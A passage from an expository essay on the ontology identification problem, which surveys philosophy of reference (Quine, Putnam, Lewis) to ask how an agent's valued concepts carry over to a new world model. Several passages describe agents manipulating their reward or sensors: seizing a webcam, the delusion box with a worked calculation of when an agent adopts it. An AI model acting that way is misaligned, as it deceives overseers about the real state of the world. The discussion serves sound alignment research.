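# Criteria for Identifying the Same Concept Across Two World Models

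## Why a change of world model raises the question

A planning agent uses a world model, a representation of what exists and how it behaves, and its goals refer to things in that model. When a better model replaces the first, those things may be missing from it. The agent or its builders then have to decide which pattern in the new model, if any, is the thing the agent valued. The usual example is an agent that wants diamond. Its builders, who know chemistry but no nuclear physics, define diamond as carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. In the model they give the agent, atoms have no smaller parts, and carbon is one basic kind of atom. The agent then learns nuclear physics, and its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no basic carbon. A physicist could tell the agent that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and electrons around it. The difficulty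 is to state the rule that makes this the right answer, in a form that also works when there is no physicist to ask.

In this example, the atomic model is the old model and the nuclear model is the new one. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) uses "concept" to mean an idea in an agent's mind that leaves out most of the detail and still lets the agent recognise new instances and predict their properties. The valued concept is the one the agent's preferences depend on, here diamond. A concept's extension is the set of things it applies to, which for diamond includes the stone in a ring and the grit on a drill bit. A utility function assigns each state of the world a number for how much the agent wants it, and this agent's function counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. The agent receives pixels from a camera and posits carbon to explain them, so carbon is a latent variable, a quantity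 that a model posits to explain observations but that no sensor reports. A candidate is a pattern in the new model that might count as the valued concept. One candidate for diamond is a set of six-proton nuclei, each bonded to four others of the same kind.

The question can arise even for an agent whose builders never wrote an explicit world model into it, because the agent can still have a model and replace it. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, for agents that can take on different goals, the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) determines an approximate model of how likely each action is to move the environment from one state to another.

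De Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, using "ontology" to mean a world model. His example is an agent whose world model is classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, but in a quantum model atoms are neither fundamental nor sharply defined. If the agent switches to a quantum model, it can no longer work out how good a given state is, and it has no basis for planning until it can. People go through something similar. The entry on the term at the online forum LessWrong gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that goals that made sense under the old view no longer refer to anything.

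### Why sensor readings will not do as the goal

An agent's builders could avoid the crisis by defining its goal over its sensory input, such as the pixels from its camera, which keep the same form even when its model of physics changes. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power, takes this approach by maximising the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the builders care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy, which the agent may learn to manipulate.

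Two worlds can give an agent exactly the same sensor readings forever, even if a sealed vault holds diamond in one and glass in the other. Any function of the readings assigns both worlds the same value, but the agent's original utility function, which counts diamond, assigns them different values. Replacing the original with a function of the readings therefore changes the agent's goal.

The difference affects how an agent acts. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a reference site about AI alignment, describes an agent that wants pictures of diamonds on its webcam. Such an agent would do well to build a machine that seizes the webcam and feeds it pictures. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, reports a similar result from Ring and Orseau, who imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Let *p* be the agent's probability that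 such a box exists, let the highest reward be 1, and let *r*, which is less than 1, be the average reward the agent expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least *p*, while not using it is worth at most *rp* + (1 − *p*). As the agent explores and *p* approaches 1, the value of using the box approaches 1 and the bound on not using it approaches *r*, so the agent eventually chooses the box. If *r* is 0.8, it does so by the time *p* exceeds five-sixths.

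Most of what people want is like the diamond in the vault. Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem* that a person can care about the happiness of people she will never meet, or hope that someone who vanished ten years ago is living well, and may never learn whether things turned out as she wished. If she saw pictures from two worlds, one of which contained a massacre that the pictures barely showed, she might rank the worlds equally even though she would much prefer the one without the massacre. Her utility depends on the true values of latent variables, not on her estimates of them.

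Latent variables belong to a model, and the model can be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants the ghosts to actually be happy, not just to believe that they are, but ghosts don't exist. This raises the question of which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model of it, correspond to the latent variables in a given agent's model, if any do. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. He considers two minds, a human with values and an AI with a better model, while de Blanc considers one agent before and after a discovery. The logical problem is the same, but de Blanc assumes that both models can be inspected, and nobody can directly inspect the variables in a human's model.

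Hibbard's cure for the delusion box is to compute utility from the model the agent learns. The agent first finds the most probable model *q* given its history *h* of actions and observations. It then sets

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where *z* runs over the possible histories of the model's internal states. In words, the agent asks what has probably been going on behind its observations and values that. False readings that the agent knows to be false add no diamond to the modelled world, so it has no reason to produce them. Hibbard shows this for two small examples and offers no general proof. The cure also has a price, which he states openly. The builders must write *u_q* before the agent has learned *q*, so they can write it only as a specification for the agent to match against whatever structures the model turns out to have. If nothing matches, the agent fails, or keeps searching.

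In the formula, Hibbard's *u* is a function of the agent's history, even though it concerns the world. Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has since extended AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions over histories of actions and percepts. To use one of these functions to make an agent want diamond, someone must be able to say how much diamond a given history indicates, which requires finding diamond in a model.

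### An agent confined to atoms

Finding diamond in AIXI's hypotheses is currently hopeless because each hypothesis is an arbitrary computer program. The programs predict the agent's inputs from its outputs, and shorter ones get more weight. Even if one of them contains a perfect simulation of the Earth, there is no general rule for counting carbon atoms from the contents of its working memory. Arbital therefore considers a variant, AIXI-atomic, whose builders have deliberately removed this obstacle.

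Every hypothesis of AIXI-atomic is a simulated universe of classical atoms, and all the simulations use the same format. A carbon atom is represented as an object of type 6 with a list of the atoms it bonds to. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose list consists of exactly four other type-6 objects. The builders also supply a fixed rule that turns simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into predicted webcam data, so the agent can test its hypotheses against what it sees. Like AIXI, the agent favours simple hypotheses, updates on evidence and chooses the action with the highest expected score, but its score is the amount of diamond. This would be a reasonable design if the universe consisted of classical atoms.

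In a universe like ours, AIXI-atomic would run into trouble with the first experiments in nuclear physics, because no simple arrangement of classical atoms predicts their results. The agent cannot conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allow it. The simplest hypothesis available to it is that a universe of classical atoms contains an enormous computer, itself made of atoms, which simulates quantum physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what that would look like to us, but it would have little to do with turning the matter around us into diamond.

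LessWrong's *Ontology identification*, a technical tutorial on the same problem, gives a second variant in which a narrow range of hypotheses is not to blame. This agent can believe in nuclear physics, but its utility function returns 0 for any universe in which it finds no type-6 objects. Let *p* be the probability the agent still gives to atomic universes, and *D*(*a*) the amount of diamond it expects from action *a* if it lives in one. The expected utility of *a* is then *p* · *D*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) · 0, and the difference between two actions *a* and *b* is *p* · (*D*(*a*) − *D*(*b*)). Evidence for nuclear physics shrinks *p* but cannot change the sign of the difference as long as *p* stays above zero. So the agent acts entirely on the wrong theory even when it is nearly certain of the right one. An agent that gives no probability to worlds without basic carbon and one that gives them all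 the same utility act alike, because both care only about worlds with basic carbon.

Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, reaches this result from a more ordinary design. Programmers train the system on outcomes they have labelled by how much diamond they contain, and attach a tool that finds atoms in the system's initial model. When the system adopts a model based on protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool finds nothing, and the system becomes indifferent among all outcomes in the theory it now believes. According to Arbital, this problem should be expected much earlier, without any new physics, when the agent finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds it already knows about and the old representation disappears.

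A commenter on Arbital's page argues that the problem in the AIXI-atomic example is artificial, because nobody would seriously write "type 6" into an agent by hand. A system that learned a concept from experience, the commenter says, could apply the same learning mechanism again when its model of physics changed, and its beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust. This seems right as a criticism of AIXI-atomic. Soares also thinks it promising for a system to reinterpret its old training data under each new model, though he adds that formalising the idea will take new insights. But the question still arises when the system relearns the concept. Applying the learning mechanism to two models yields two concepts, and to say that the system's beliefs "adjust" correctly is to say that these are the same concept. That judgement needs a criterion, even if the criterion is only agreement on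 the training data.

### What a criterion of sameness has to do

A criterion should at least find a match where one exists. For example, atoms with six protons are carbon, and if the criterion misses this match, an agent that values carbon becomes indifferent to the world it lives in.

A criterion should also identify when a concept has no match in the other model. Wentworth's examples include ghosts and perpetual motion machines. Pärnpuu (2016), in the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, imagines a system whose goal is to find its owner's sister when the owner has no sister. This requirement is easy to overlook because a procedure that searches for the best fit always returns something, and for the sister it will return some other woman. Matching can also fail for concepts that are neither fictional nor mistaken. One proposed kind of shared concept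 is the natural latent, a latent variable that makes several observables independent of one another and that an agent can recover from each of them alone. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, note that many sets of observables have no such variable, even approximately.

When there are several candidates, the criterion has to select one. Suppose the builders identify diamond as the cause of certain labelled photographs. LessWrong's tutorial notes that the light coming off the stone caused the photographs, but so did the stone, the geological pressure that formed it and the laws of physics. The choice matters most in novel cases, which the agent met or could describe only under the new model. Familiar cases, which it had already classified under the old model, often fit more than one candidate.

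Finally, the criterion must be usable before anyone knows the answer. Arbital's *Diamond maximizer* defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts. This is a good definition, but the builders of an atomic agent could not have written it because they did not know about protons. Builders today are in the same position about whatever may lie beneath quarks and quantum fields. Telling the agent to ask its programmers when in doubt does not solve this problem, since "programmer" is also a concept in the old model. An agent that can no longer identify carbon atoms may also be unable to identify the people it believed were made of them.

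Discussions of ontological crises tend to conflate three separate questions: which candidate is the same concept, how similar two concepts are, and whether the agent should go on valuing the match. Similarity comes in degrees, so some candidate is always the most similar, even if none is the same concept. In a world model without ghosts, for example, the closest match to a ghost might be the memories that living people have of the dead, but those memories are not ghosts. Small differences can also add up over a long series of models, so that each model has a concept very like the one before but the last is nothing like the first. Sameness doesn't fade in this way, because if each concept is the same as the one before, the last is the same as the first.

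Whether an agent still values something is a separate question from whether it has identified the same concept in its new model. Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who stops believing in God but goes on helping the poor, now out of concern for the common good. Her goal survives even though nothing in her new model matches its old foundation. Conversely, someone who learns exactly what is in a sausage has identified it perfectly but may no longer want to eat one. According to Arbital, the two questions are not separate near the edges of a concept, because redefining a valued category in terms of its parts already decides what the agent will care about in cases it has never met. Those cases need care, but in central cases one can ask whether six-proton nuclei are carbon without asking whether diamond is worth having.

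There are four criteria for judging whether a candidate concept in the new model is the same as the concept the agent valued in the old one. Same extension means that the candidate applies to the same things as the valued concept among the familiar cases. Same causal role means that its causes and effects in the new model match those of the valued concept in the old model. Same compression means that it captures the regularity that allowed the old concept to shorten the description of the data. Same decision role means that the agent's choices depend on it in the way they used to depend on the valued concept.

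## Same extension on familiar cases

An agent that changes its world model still has a record of what it counted as diamond before the change, and the same-extension criterion tests candidate concepts in the new model against that record. Let *F* be the set of familiar cases. Let *C*(*x*) be 1 if the old concept applied to case *x* and 0 if it did not, and let *t*(*x*) be the description of the same case in the new model. A candidate *C′* is the old concept if *C′*(*t*(*x*)) = *C*(*x*) for every *x* in *F*. For example, if the agent counted the stone in a ring as diamond but not a window pane, the candidate must include the stone and exclude the pane.

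The main attraction of this criterion is that anyone can check it by going through the list of familiar cases and looking for a disagreement. It also keeps the agent's past judgements, so the agent never finds that the stones it has been collecting as diamonds were something else. Scientists also value keeping past judgements when they redefine a term. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of the International Astronomical Union's 2006 definition of "planet", which excluded only Pluto from the nine bodies that astronomers had called planets.

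Pluto also shows that scientists do not apply the criterion strictly. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, and he wanted the new concept to resemble the old. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, he did not require the same extension, and he accepted changes even to clear cases if they made the concept more useful. In his example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but the biologists' concept does not. Peter Strawson objected that replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one changes the subject. That change may not trouble a biologist, but an agent that valued fish would stop protecting whales if it adopted the biologists' concept, and it would matter whether the agent had corrected a mistake or lost part of its goal.

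### How many candidates pass

Mined diamonds contain carbon-12 and carbon-13, whose nuclei have six protons and either six or seven neutrons. The diamonds are so old that any carbon-14, which is radioactive and has eight neutrons, has decayed. If all the familiar diamonds were mined, the candidates "six protons and any number of neutrons" and "six protons and six or seven neutrons" both fit every one of them, but only the first fits a diamond grown from carbon-14. The agent could not describe such a diamond while it took carbon to be a basic kind of atom.

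Suppose the new model allows *n* kinds of novel case, such as a carbon-14 diamond, an antimatter diamond, and a diamond with heavier particles called muons in place of electrons. A candidate can include or exclude each kind independently, so 2ⁿ candidates agree on all the familiar cases. With three kinds there are 8 such candidates, and with twenty there are 1,048,576.

Taking a majority among these candidates does not help. For any kind of novel case, each candidate that includes it has a partner that excludes it and is otherwise identical, so exactly half of the candidates include it. Vidal makes this point about machine learning in a university lecture slide, *Unbiased Learner*. A learner that considers every possible set of cases drawn from a collection *X* starts with 2^|X| hypotheses. If it keeps every hypothesis that fits its examples, the remaining hypotheses split evenly on each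 unseen example, so it cannot generalise. Each further label halves the number of hypotheses but leaves the rest evenly split on whatever is still unlabelled. Practical learners avoid this by ignoring most hypotheses from the start, so that restriction, rather than agreement with past cases, determines which candidate they choose.

Experience alone cannot pick out the sensible candidates among the 2ⁿ, as Nelson Goodman's predicate "grue" shows. An object is grue if it is examined before a certain time *t* and is green, or if it is not examined before *t* and is blue. Every emerald that people examined before *t* and found green was also grue, so their observations fit "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses disagree about the colour of every emerald not examined before *t*, but neither requires any emerald to change colour.

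The same construction works for the diamond agent. Let *t* be the moment when it changes models, and take the candidate "examined before *t* and diamond, or not examined before *t* and glass". This candidate agrees with "diamond" on every familiar case, but an agent that adopted it would start manufacturing glass.

Which predicates look contrived depends on the vocabulary one starts from. Goodman showed this by defining a partner predicate, "bleen", which covers things that are blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *t*, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions the date. An agent that changes models changes its vocabulary, so it can't disqualify such predicates just because their definitions mention a date. Goodman and David Lewis each proposed a standard to add to past agreement.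 Goodman preferred the predicates that people had relied on most in past predictions. That favours "green", but "nucleus with six protons" has no such history in a model the agent adopted yesterday. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, whatever words anyone uses.

### Cutting the cases into objects

The definition of the criterion took the function *t* for granted, as if the new model always contained a recognisable counterpart of each familiar case. The philosopher W. V. Quine gives a reason to doubt this in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagines a linguist studying an unknown language who notices that a speaker assents to "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit is in view. The linguist is inclined to translate the word as "rabbit", but it might apply to brief temporal stages of rabbits or to attached parts of rabbits. It might also name the single scattered object that all rabbits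 together make up, or the universal property of rabbithood. The speaker would assent on the same occasions whichever of these the word meant.

Pointing does not help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit stage and at a part of a rabbit. The linguist could point twice at one rabbit and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but would first need to translate the word for "same", and Quine observes that a translator can always adjust that translation to compensate. If "gavagai" is translated as "rabbit stage", the word that seemed to mean "is the same as" can be translated as "is a stage of the same rabbit as", and the speaker's answers still come out true. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, summarises the claim as one about equally good schemes of interpretation that divide the world into different objects but hardly affect which sentences come out true. Quine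 concludes that, across two languages, the idea that two terms apply to the same things is no clearer than the idea that one translates the other. If he is right, sameness of extension cannot explain what makes a match between two models correct, because it already presupposes a match.

A mistake here could change what an agent does. Suppose an agent wants as many diamonds as possible. Its old model contains lasting stones, but its new one contains only arrangements of matter that each exist for a year. If the agent matches "diamond" with these arrangements, one stone that lasts three years counts as three diamonds, while two stones that each last one year count as two in total. The agent used to prefer the two stones, but now it prefers the one. It can avoid this by also translating "how many" so that all the arrangements that make up one stone count once. But then it has to match its concepts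 of number and identity as well as its concept of diamond, and the list of things it has called diamond does not determine how.

The agent has an advantage over the linguist because it has used both models. Quine considers a bilingual in a similar position, for whom the same circumstances prompt assent to "Bachelor" and to the Spanish "Soltero". In his view, this shows that the two words match as one-word sentences, but it leaves open whether either term applies to men, to stages of men or to parts of men. Within English, one can rule out stages and parts by asking whether the speaker accepts "All bachelors are unmarried men and vice versa", but between languages this test works only after someone has translated "all" and "are".

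Builders who can read an agent's data structures know more than Quine's linguist, who observes only behaviour. They can see, for example, whether the old model keeps one record for each stone or one for each moment of its existence. They still have to decide what in the new model corresponds to that record. Goodman proposed a looser standard, extensional isomorphism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a relation between the whole system of old concepts and the whole system of new ones. A stone could then correspond to a series of stages, provided that the relations among the concepts carried over. But applying this standard requires knowing how the concept of diamond relates to the agent's other concepts, which a list of diamonds doesn't show.

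### Concepts that coincide by accident

Even if the two models agree about objects, and the familiar cases include every diamond that exists, having the same extension is too weak a criterion for being the same concept. The standard example is from Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*: "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to exactly the same creatures, but they do not mean the same thing. Hilary Putnam (1975) notes in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* that the example assumes every creature with one organ has the other. Insects have hearts but no kidneys, so the assumption is false, but any two concepts that happen to apply to the same things would make the same point.

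An agent that acts on its values could itself end the overlap between creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. If it wants there to be many creatures with hearts, it might build animals that have a heart and an artificial filter in place of kidneys. An agent that valued creatures with kidneys would not value these animals, although the two agents had agreed about every earlier creature.

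Quine's 1960 book has a similar example. The American five-cent piece once had an Indian head on one side and a buffalo on the other, so every Indian nickel was a buffalo nickel. Quine asks what people would make of a coin with the usual head but a different design on the back. A novice might conclude that there are two kinds of Indian nickel, while an expert might conclude that the coin is a fake. The novice and the expert agree about every real nickel but would disagree about this hypothetical one.

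### The same tests for different stuff

In these examples, two concepts happen to cover the same things. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, describes the opposite situation, in which two people have the same beliefs and recognise things in the same way but mean different things. He imagines a planet, Twin Earth, almost exactly like ours. The liquid in its lakes looks and tastes like water, and people there call it "water", but it has a different chemical formula, which Putnam abbreviates to XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam argues that an English speaker on Earth nevertheless used "water" for H₂O, while his double on Twin Earth, who could have had all the same thoughts, used it for XYZ.

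Imagine two copies of an artificial agent with identical old models, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth. When they learn chemistry, the copy on Earth should match its concept of water with H₂O, and the copy on Twin Earth should match its concept with XYZ. Nothing in the old model explains this difference. The familiar cases don't determine the right match either, because every sample on Earth is H₂O and so fits both "H₂O" and "H₂O or XYZ". The agent's method of recognising water supports "H₂O or XYZ", since it would have accepted a glass of XYZ.

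Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, objects that modern chemistry rules out Putnam's XYZ. The number of elements is limited, and water has so many measurable properties that no other compound could share them all. This is a fair criticism of the example, but Putnam's argument does not depend on that example. He says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and his ideas of the two trees are exactly alike, yet when he says "elm" he still refers to elms. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons later adapted the Twin Earth story to moral words.

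### Agreement on all possible cases

One repair is to require the candidate to agree with the old concept on every possible case, not only the familiar ones. This separates hearts from kidneys, because an animal could have one without the other. But we can describe possible cases only within some model. The diamond agent's old model cannot represent a carbon-14 diamond, so the two candidates that disagree about it remain tied. The new model can represent it, but the old concept does not determine whether it counts. Settling that means deciding which candidate is the old concept, which is what the criterion was meant to determine. Friedrich Waismann and Mark Wilson have argued that past usage may not determine whether a concept applies in some novel cases.

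Quine compares terms by how a speaker would respond to every possible pattern of sensory stimulation, so he does not have to choose a model. This correctly separates "Indian nickel" from "buffalo nickel" for a novice. It does not separate them for an expert who is so sure of the facts about coins that no experience would change his mind, so it treats a firm belief as part of a concept. The method also cannot distinguish diamond from glass in a sealed vault, or H₂O from XYZ in 1750.

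A complete list of possible worlds would still leave a choice to make. Putnam considers someone who points at a glass and explains that "this is water", and he distinguishes two rules that the explanation might express:

- Something in a world *W* is water if it is the same liquid as the sample in *W*.
- Something in a world *W* is water if it is the same liquid as the sample in the actual world.

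The rules agree about every liquid in the actual world. They disagree about a possible world in which the glass and the lakes contain XYZ. Those lakes are full of water under the rule that uses the local sample but contain none under the rule that uses the actual sample. Putnam thinks speakers intend the actual sample. If an agent ranked worlds by how much water they contained, the choice of rule would determine whether it ranked a world of XYZ lakes level with ours or at the bottom.

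### Whatever shares the nature of the samples

Putnam's view suggests another repair, which treats the familiar cases as samples. On this view, water is whatever is the same liquid as most of the stuff that people have called water, and finding out what that includes may take a great deal of science. Similarly, an agent that has never had an opinion about carbon-14 needs only to find out what its diamonds have in common and whether a carbon-14 diamond has it too.

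This repair also allows for mistakes about familiar cases. Putnam imagines a piece of metal that nobody in Archimedes' time could have distinguished from gold but that a modern laboratory could. Archimedes would have called it gold. Under a strict same-extension criterion, the modern concept of gold would fail to match his, because it excludes something he included. Putnam thinks that the concept is the same and that Archimedes would have been wrong. Archimedes might have seen the metal separate into two others when melted, and he would then have begun to doubt that it was gold. Putnam's view seems to describe better what happens when people learn more about a substance, but it does not guarantee that every past judgement will still count as correct.

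It is still hard to say what the "nature" of the samples is. Putnam counts two liquids as the same if they agree in their important physical properties, and he adds that importance "is an interest-relative notion". A substance's composition usually matters most, but "water" can mean the pure compound in one conversation and the contents of Lake Michigan in another. Similarly, an engineer would count a laboratory-grown stone as diamond because it has the same crystal structure as a mined one, while a buyer who cares about origin might want only diamonds that formed underground. If all the familiar samples came from mines, they share both the structure and the origin. Norton describes the general form of this difficulty, the "qua problem". Someone who points at a cat and says "cat" has not shown whether the word covers cats, furry things or all living things.

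Sometimes the samples have no single nature. The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ chemically but have the same texture. Putnam says that if H₂O and XYZ had both been common on Earth, we would say there were two kinds of water. He also notes that the cases of some diseases share only their symptoms, and he thinks that superficial features then determine what belongs. To follow these rules, an agent would need to know which differences between samples count as differences in their nature. For example, a chemist would say that mined diamonds all contain one element, but a nuclear physicist could sort their atoms into two isotopes.

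### When few candidates are available

How much a disagreement between two models matters depends on how many possible referents the new model offers. Norton compares the problem to finding the number of coins in a bag by weighing them. If each coin weighs about 5 grams and the contents weigh 51, there are ten coins, because the number must be whole. Similarly, a small disagreement between two theories need not change what a term refers to if the new theory contains nothing else nearby for it to refer to. Thermodynamics treats the energy of a body at a fixed temperature as constant, while statistical physics allows it to fluctuate slightly. The two theories still assign the same temperatures to objects of ordinary size, and Norton argues that they refer to the same quantity because no other quantity would fit equally well. If the candidates were as close together as the rational numbers,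 even a slight disagreement would change the referent.

The counting argument assumed the dense situation, in which any combination of novel cases makes a candidate. If the new model contains only a few suitable quantities, agreement on familiar cases may leave just one, and then the criterion works. But Norton offers no simple way to decide which situation we are in, and thinks the answer depends on whether we take scientific theories to describe a reality independent of them.

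His other main example, mass, also seems less favourable to his case than he suggests. He points out that Newton's theory and relativity assign the same mass to the moon and to other slow-moving bodies. But relativity has two quantities that fit, rest mass and a relativistic mass that grows with speed, and they differ noticeably only at speeds far higher than those in the familiar cases. Agreement on those cases rules out charge, volume and almost every other quantity in the new theory, but it does not determine which of the two kinds of mass matches Newton's, however many slow-moving bodies we compare.

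## Same causal role: the place of a term in a theory

The same-causal-role criterion compares causes and effects instead of past cases. A record of past cases leaves out most of what an agent knew about a concept. An agent that has studied animals knows which of them have hearts, but it also knows that hearts pump blood and kidneys filter it. If a candidate concept applies only to things that pump blood, it cannot be the old concept of a kidney, even if every animal with one organ has the other.

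Applying the criterion requires describing a thing's causes and effects without using the word for it. David Lewis worked out a general way to do this in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970).

### Lewis's method

Lewis starts with a theory that introduces new terms. Every other word in it is an old term, one that speakers understood before the theory came along. Old terms need not describe observations. In the following small theory, "heat" is the only new term, and "hotter" just means that a thermometer reads higher:

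- When a hotter body rests against a colder one, heat passes from the hotter to the colder, and the colder gains as much as the hotter loses.
- The more heat a given body holds, the higher a thermometer reads on it.
- Rubbing two bodies together increases the heat in both.

The first step is to join the three sentences with "and", so that the theory becomes one sentence, *T*(heat). The second is to replace "heat" with a variable wherever it occurs. The result, *T*(*x*), is a condition that a thing may or may not satisfy, and whatever satisfies it realises the theory. The third step is to write "there is an *x* such that *T*(*x*)". Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey, who noticed that it has the same consequences as the original theory for everything one can state in old terms. Finally, Lewis defines the new term:

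heat = the one *x* such that *T*(*x*).

When a theory has several new terms, we replace each with a different variable and look for a list of things that together satisfy the whole sentence. The theory can therefore define "heat" partly in terms of "insulator" and "insulator" partly in terms of "heat" without circularity.

Suppose the new model contains only particles that move and collide. The number of particles in a body cannot be heat, because it stays the same when the body warms up. The average energy of a particle's random motion rises with the thermometer reading, but it fails the first sentence. If a hot coin lies at the bottom of a bath, the average falls a great deal in the coin and hardly rises in the water. The energy of all the body's motion, including its motion as a whole, fails the second sentence, because throwing a stone increases this energy without changing the thermometer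 reading. The total energy of the particles' random motion satisfies all three sentences, so that is what "heat" names. (Twice that energy would also satisfy them, but this only changes the unit.)

Lewis (1972) argues in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* that the identification of heat with molecular motion can follow from a new theory and the existing definition of heat. This happens when the new theory implies that molecular motion, and nothing else, fills the role that the old theory gives to heat. Lewis notes that philosophers had usually described such identifications as voluntary, chosen because they make science simpler. On his account, an agent that accepts such a new theory and keeps its definition of heat is committed to the identification.

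Establishing that "nothing else" fits a theory requires a good deal of knowledge. Lewis gives the example of biologists who posit a hormone, a substance of unknown composition that certain cells secrete and that regulates certain reactions. Biochemists may later find a compound that does all this, but they also need to know that no other compound does. The diamond agent's builders would have the same problem if their theory of carbon said only that each atom can bond to four others of its kind. Silicon and germanium form crystals with the same arrangement, so at least three elements would realise the theory. Carnap's treatment would let "carbon" name one of the three without specifying which. Lewis thinks the term would name nothing, since any choice would be arbitrary and theorists can reasonably hope to do better. The builders could add that carbon burns to form a gas, which silicon and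 germanium do not. Strengthening a theory in this way makes it less likely to have several realisers but more likely to have none.

The criterion can also decide between candidates that agree on familiar cases. Suppose the old theory implies that any atom that bonds and burns in these ways is carbon. Carbon-14 atoms do both, so "six protons and any number of neutrons" fits the theory better than "six protons and six or seven neutrons", which leaves them out.

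A term can still name different things in different possible worlds. Lewis lets it name whatever realises the theory in each world, so "heat" would name a fluid in a world where that fluid did everything in the list. Similarly, XYZ counts as water under the rule that uses the local sample.

### When the old theory is partly false

Many eighteenth-century scientists believed that heat was a fluid, called caloric, and that no process created or destroyed it. If we replace the third sentence of the small theory with "No process creates or destroys heat", the energy of random motion no longer realises it, because a drill boring into metal keeps producing this energy for as long as it turns. Strictly applied, the method implies that heat does not exist, so an agent with the goal of keeping heat in a house would have nothing left to do.

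Lewis therefore allows a term to name whatever comes nearest to realising its theory, if it comes near enough. He suggests finding a slightly weaker theory, *T*′, that all and only the near-realisers of *T* satisfy, and treating *T*′ as the real definition. A simple *T*′ requires only two of the three sentences. The energy of random motion then qualifies, because it satisfies the first two. But the energy of all motion, including the motion of bodies as wholes, also qualifies. It satisfies the first sentence and the third, since it only changes form when the drill slows down. One can choose between these two realisers only by deciding that the link with thermometers matters more than conservation. That decision seems right for heat, but the method does not require it.

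Lewis also does not say how near is near enough. His later *Naming the Colours* again requires only that something do what the theory describes "(or near enough)". *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism* (2010) holds that scientists often introduce a term with a metaphor, and that the term refers if they find something "(roughly)" similar to what the metaphor implies. The difficulty in both cases is deciding how close the match must be.

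There may be no exact answer. Stich, Ramsey and Garon argued in 1990 that if the brain contains no states with a certain internal causal structure, then people have no beliefs. This follows only if having that structure is part of the definition of "belief", and Stich later decided there was no fact of the matter. Papineau (1996) agrees that the question is indeterminate, but for somewhat different reasons. An agent that wanted people to have true beliefs would still have to act one way or the other.

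An agent that changes its model many times also raises the question of which version defines a term. Lewis considers using the current version of the theory, but then the term's meaning changes slightly with every revision. If the original version always supplies the definition, the meaning stays fixed. But theories rarely survive intact, so the term will name something only if near-realisers count. It would also follow that a historian of physics knows more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis thought either position was defensible despite its drawbacks and hoped for one in between, which he could not describe. For an agent with a fixed goal, the original version seems the safer choice.

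### Did "dephlogisticated air" pick out oxygen?

The chemists Johann Becher and Georg Stahl explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that combustible materials supposedly contained and released when they burned. In the 1780s Antoine Lavoisier proposed instead that a burning material combines with oxygen. Lewis uses "phlogiston" as an example of a term that names nothing, because nothing comes close to realising the theory.

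"Dephlogisticated air" is a harder case. According to the Science History Institute's *Joseph Priestley*, on 1 August 1774 Priestley isolated a gas in which a candle burned longer and more strongly than in any air he had tested. He thought the gas could absorb the most phlogiston from a burning substance, so he named it dephlogisticated air. If the name means "air without its phlogiston", it refers to nothing, because air never contained phlogiston. But the gas was oxygen, and much of what Priestley reported about it was true.

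Philip Kitcher answers that the name referred to oxygen on some occasions and to nothing on others. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) sets out the general theory. We identify what a speaker referred to by finding the hypothesis that best explains why the speaker said those words at that moment. Scientists intend to use words as their colleagues do, to refer to natural kinds, and to refer to things they can specify. These intentions can conflict, and different ones may prevail on different occasions. When Priestley described how a candle burned in the gas, he intended to talk about the stuff in front of him, which was oxygen. But when he explained the gas as air that had lost its phlogiston, he intended to talk about whatever fitted that description, and nothing fitted it.

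It is hard to see how to sort Priestley's utterances by intention without using knowledge he lacked. He believed that the gas in the vessel fit the description, so he had no reason to prefer one intention to the other, and many of his sentences probably involved both. We notice a conflict only because we know that the gas did not fit the description. Asking what he would have said if he had learned about oxygen does not obviously help, since the answer might show only how he would have changed his usage.

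Chemists at the time communicated without settling this. *Reference, Natural Kinds and Elements* describes how they wrote to colleagues who held the rival theory and used several names for one gas interchangeably. "Dephlogisticated air" corresponded almost exactly to the other names for oxygen, although "dephlogisticated" had no counterpart in the new chemistry. A compound expression can therefore have a match even when one of its parts has none. Kitcher's solution is less useful for an artificial agent. If its builders stored the goal "collect dephlogisticated air" as a single line of code, there is no series of utterances to sort. The agent either starts collecting oxygen or finds nothing to collect.

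### What a successful theory leaves to its successor

Gerhard Schurz has proved that some expressions of an old theory must have counterparts in the new one. Schurz, in *Preservation of Empirical Success and Intertheoretical Correspondence*, explains the theorem and applies it to phlogiston. Let φ be an expression of the old theory, such as "is rich in phlogiston". The theorem requires four things:

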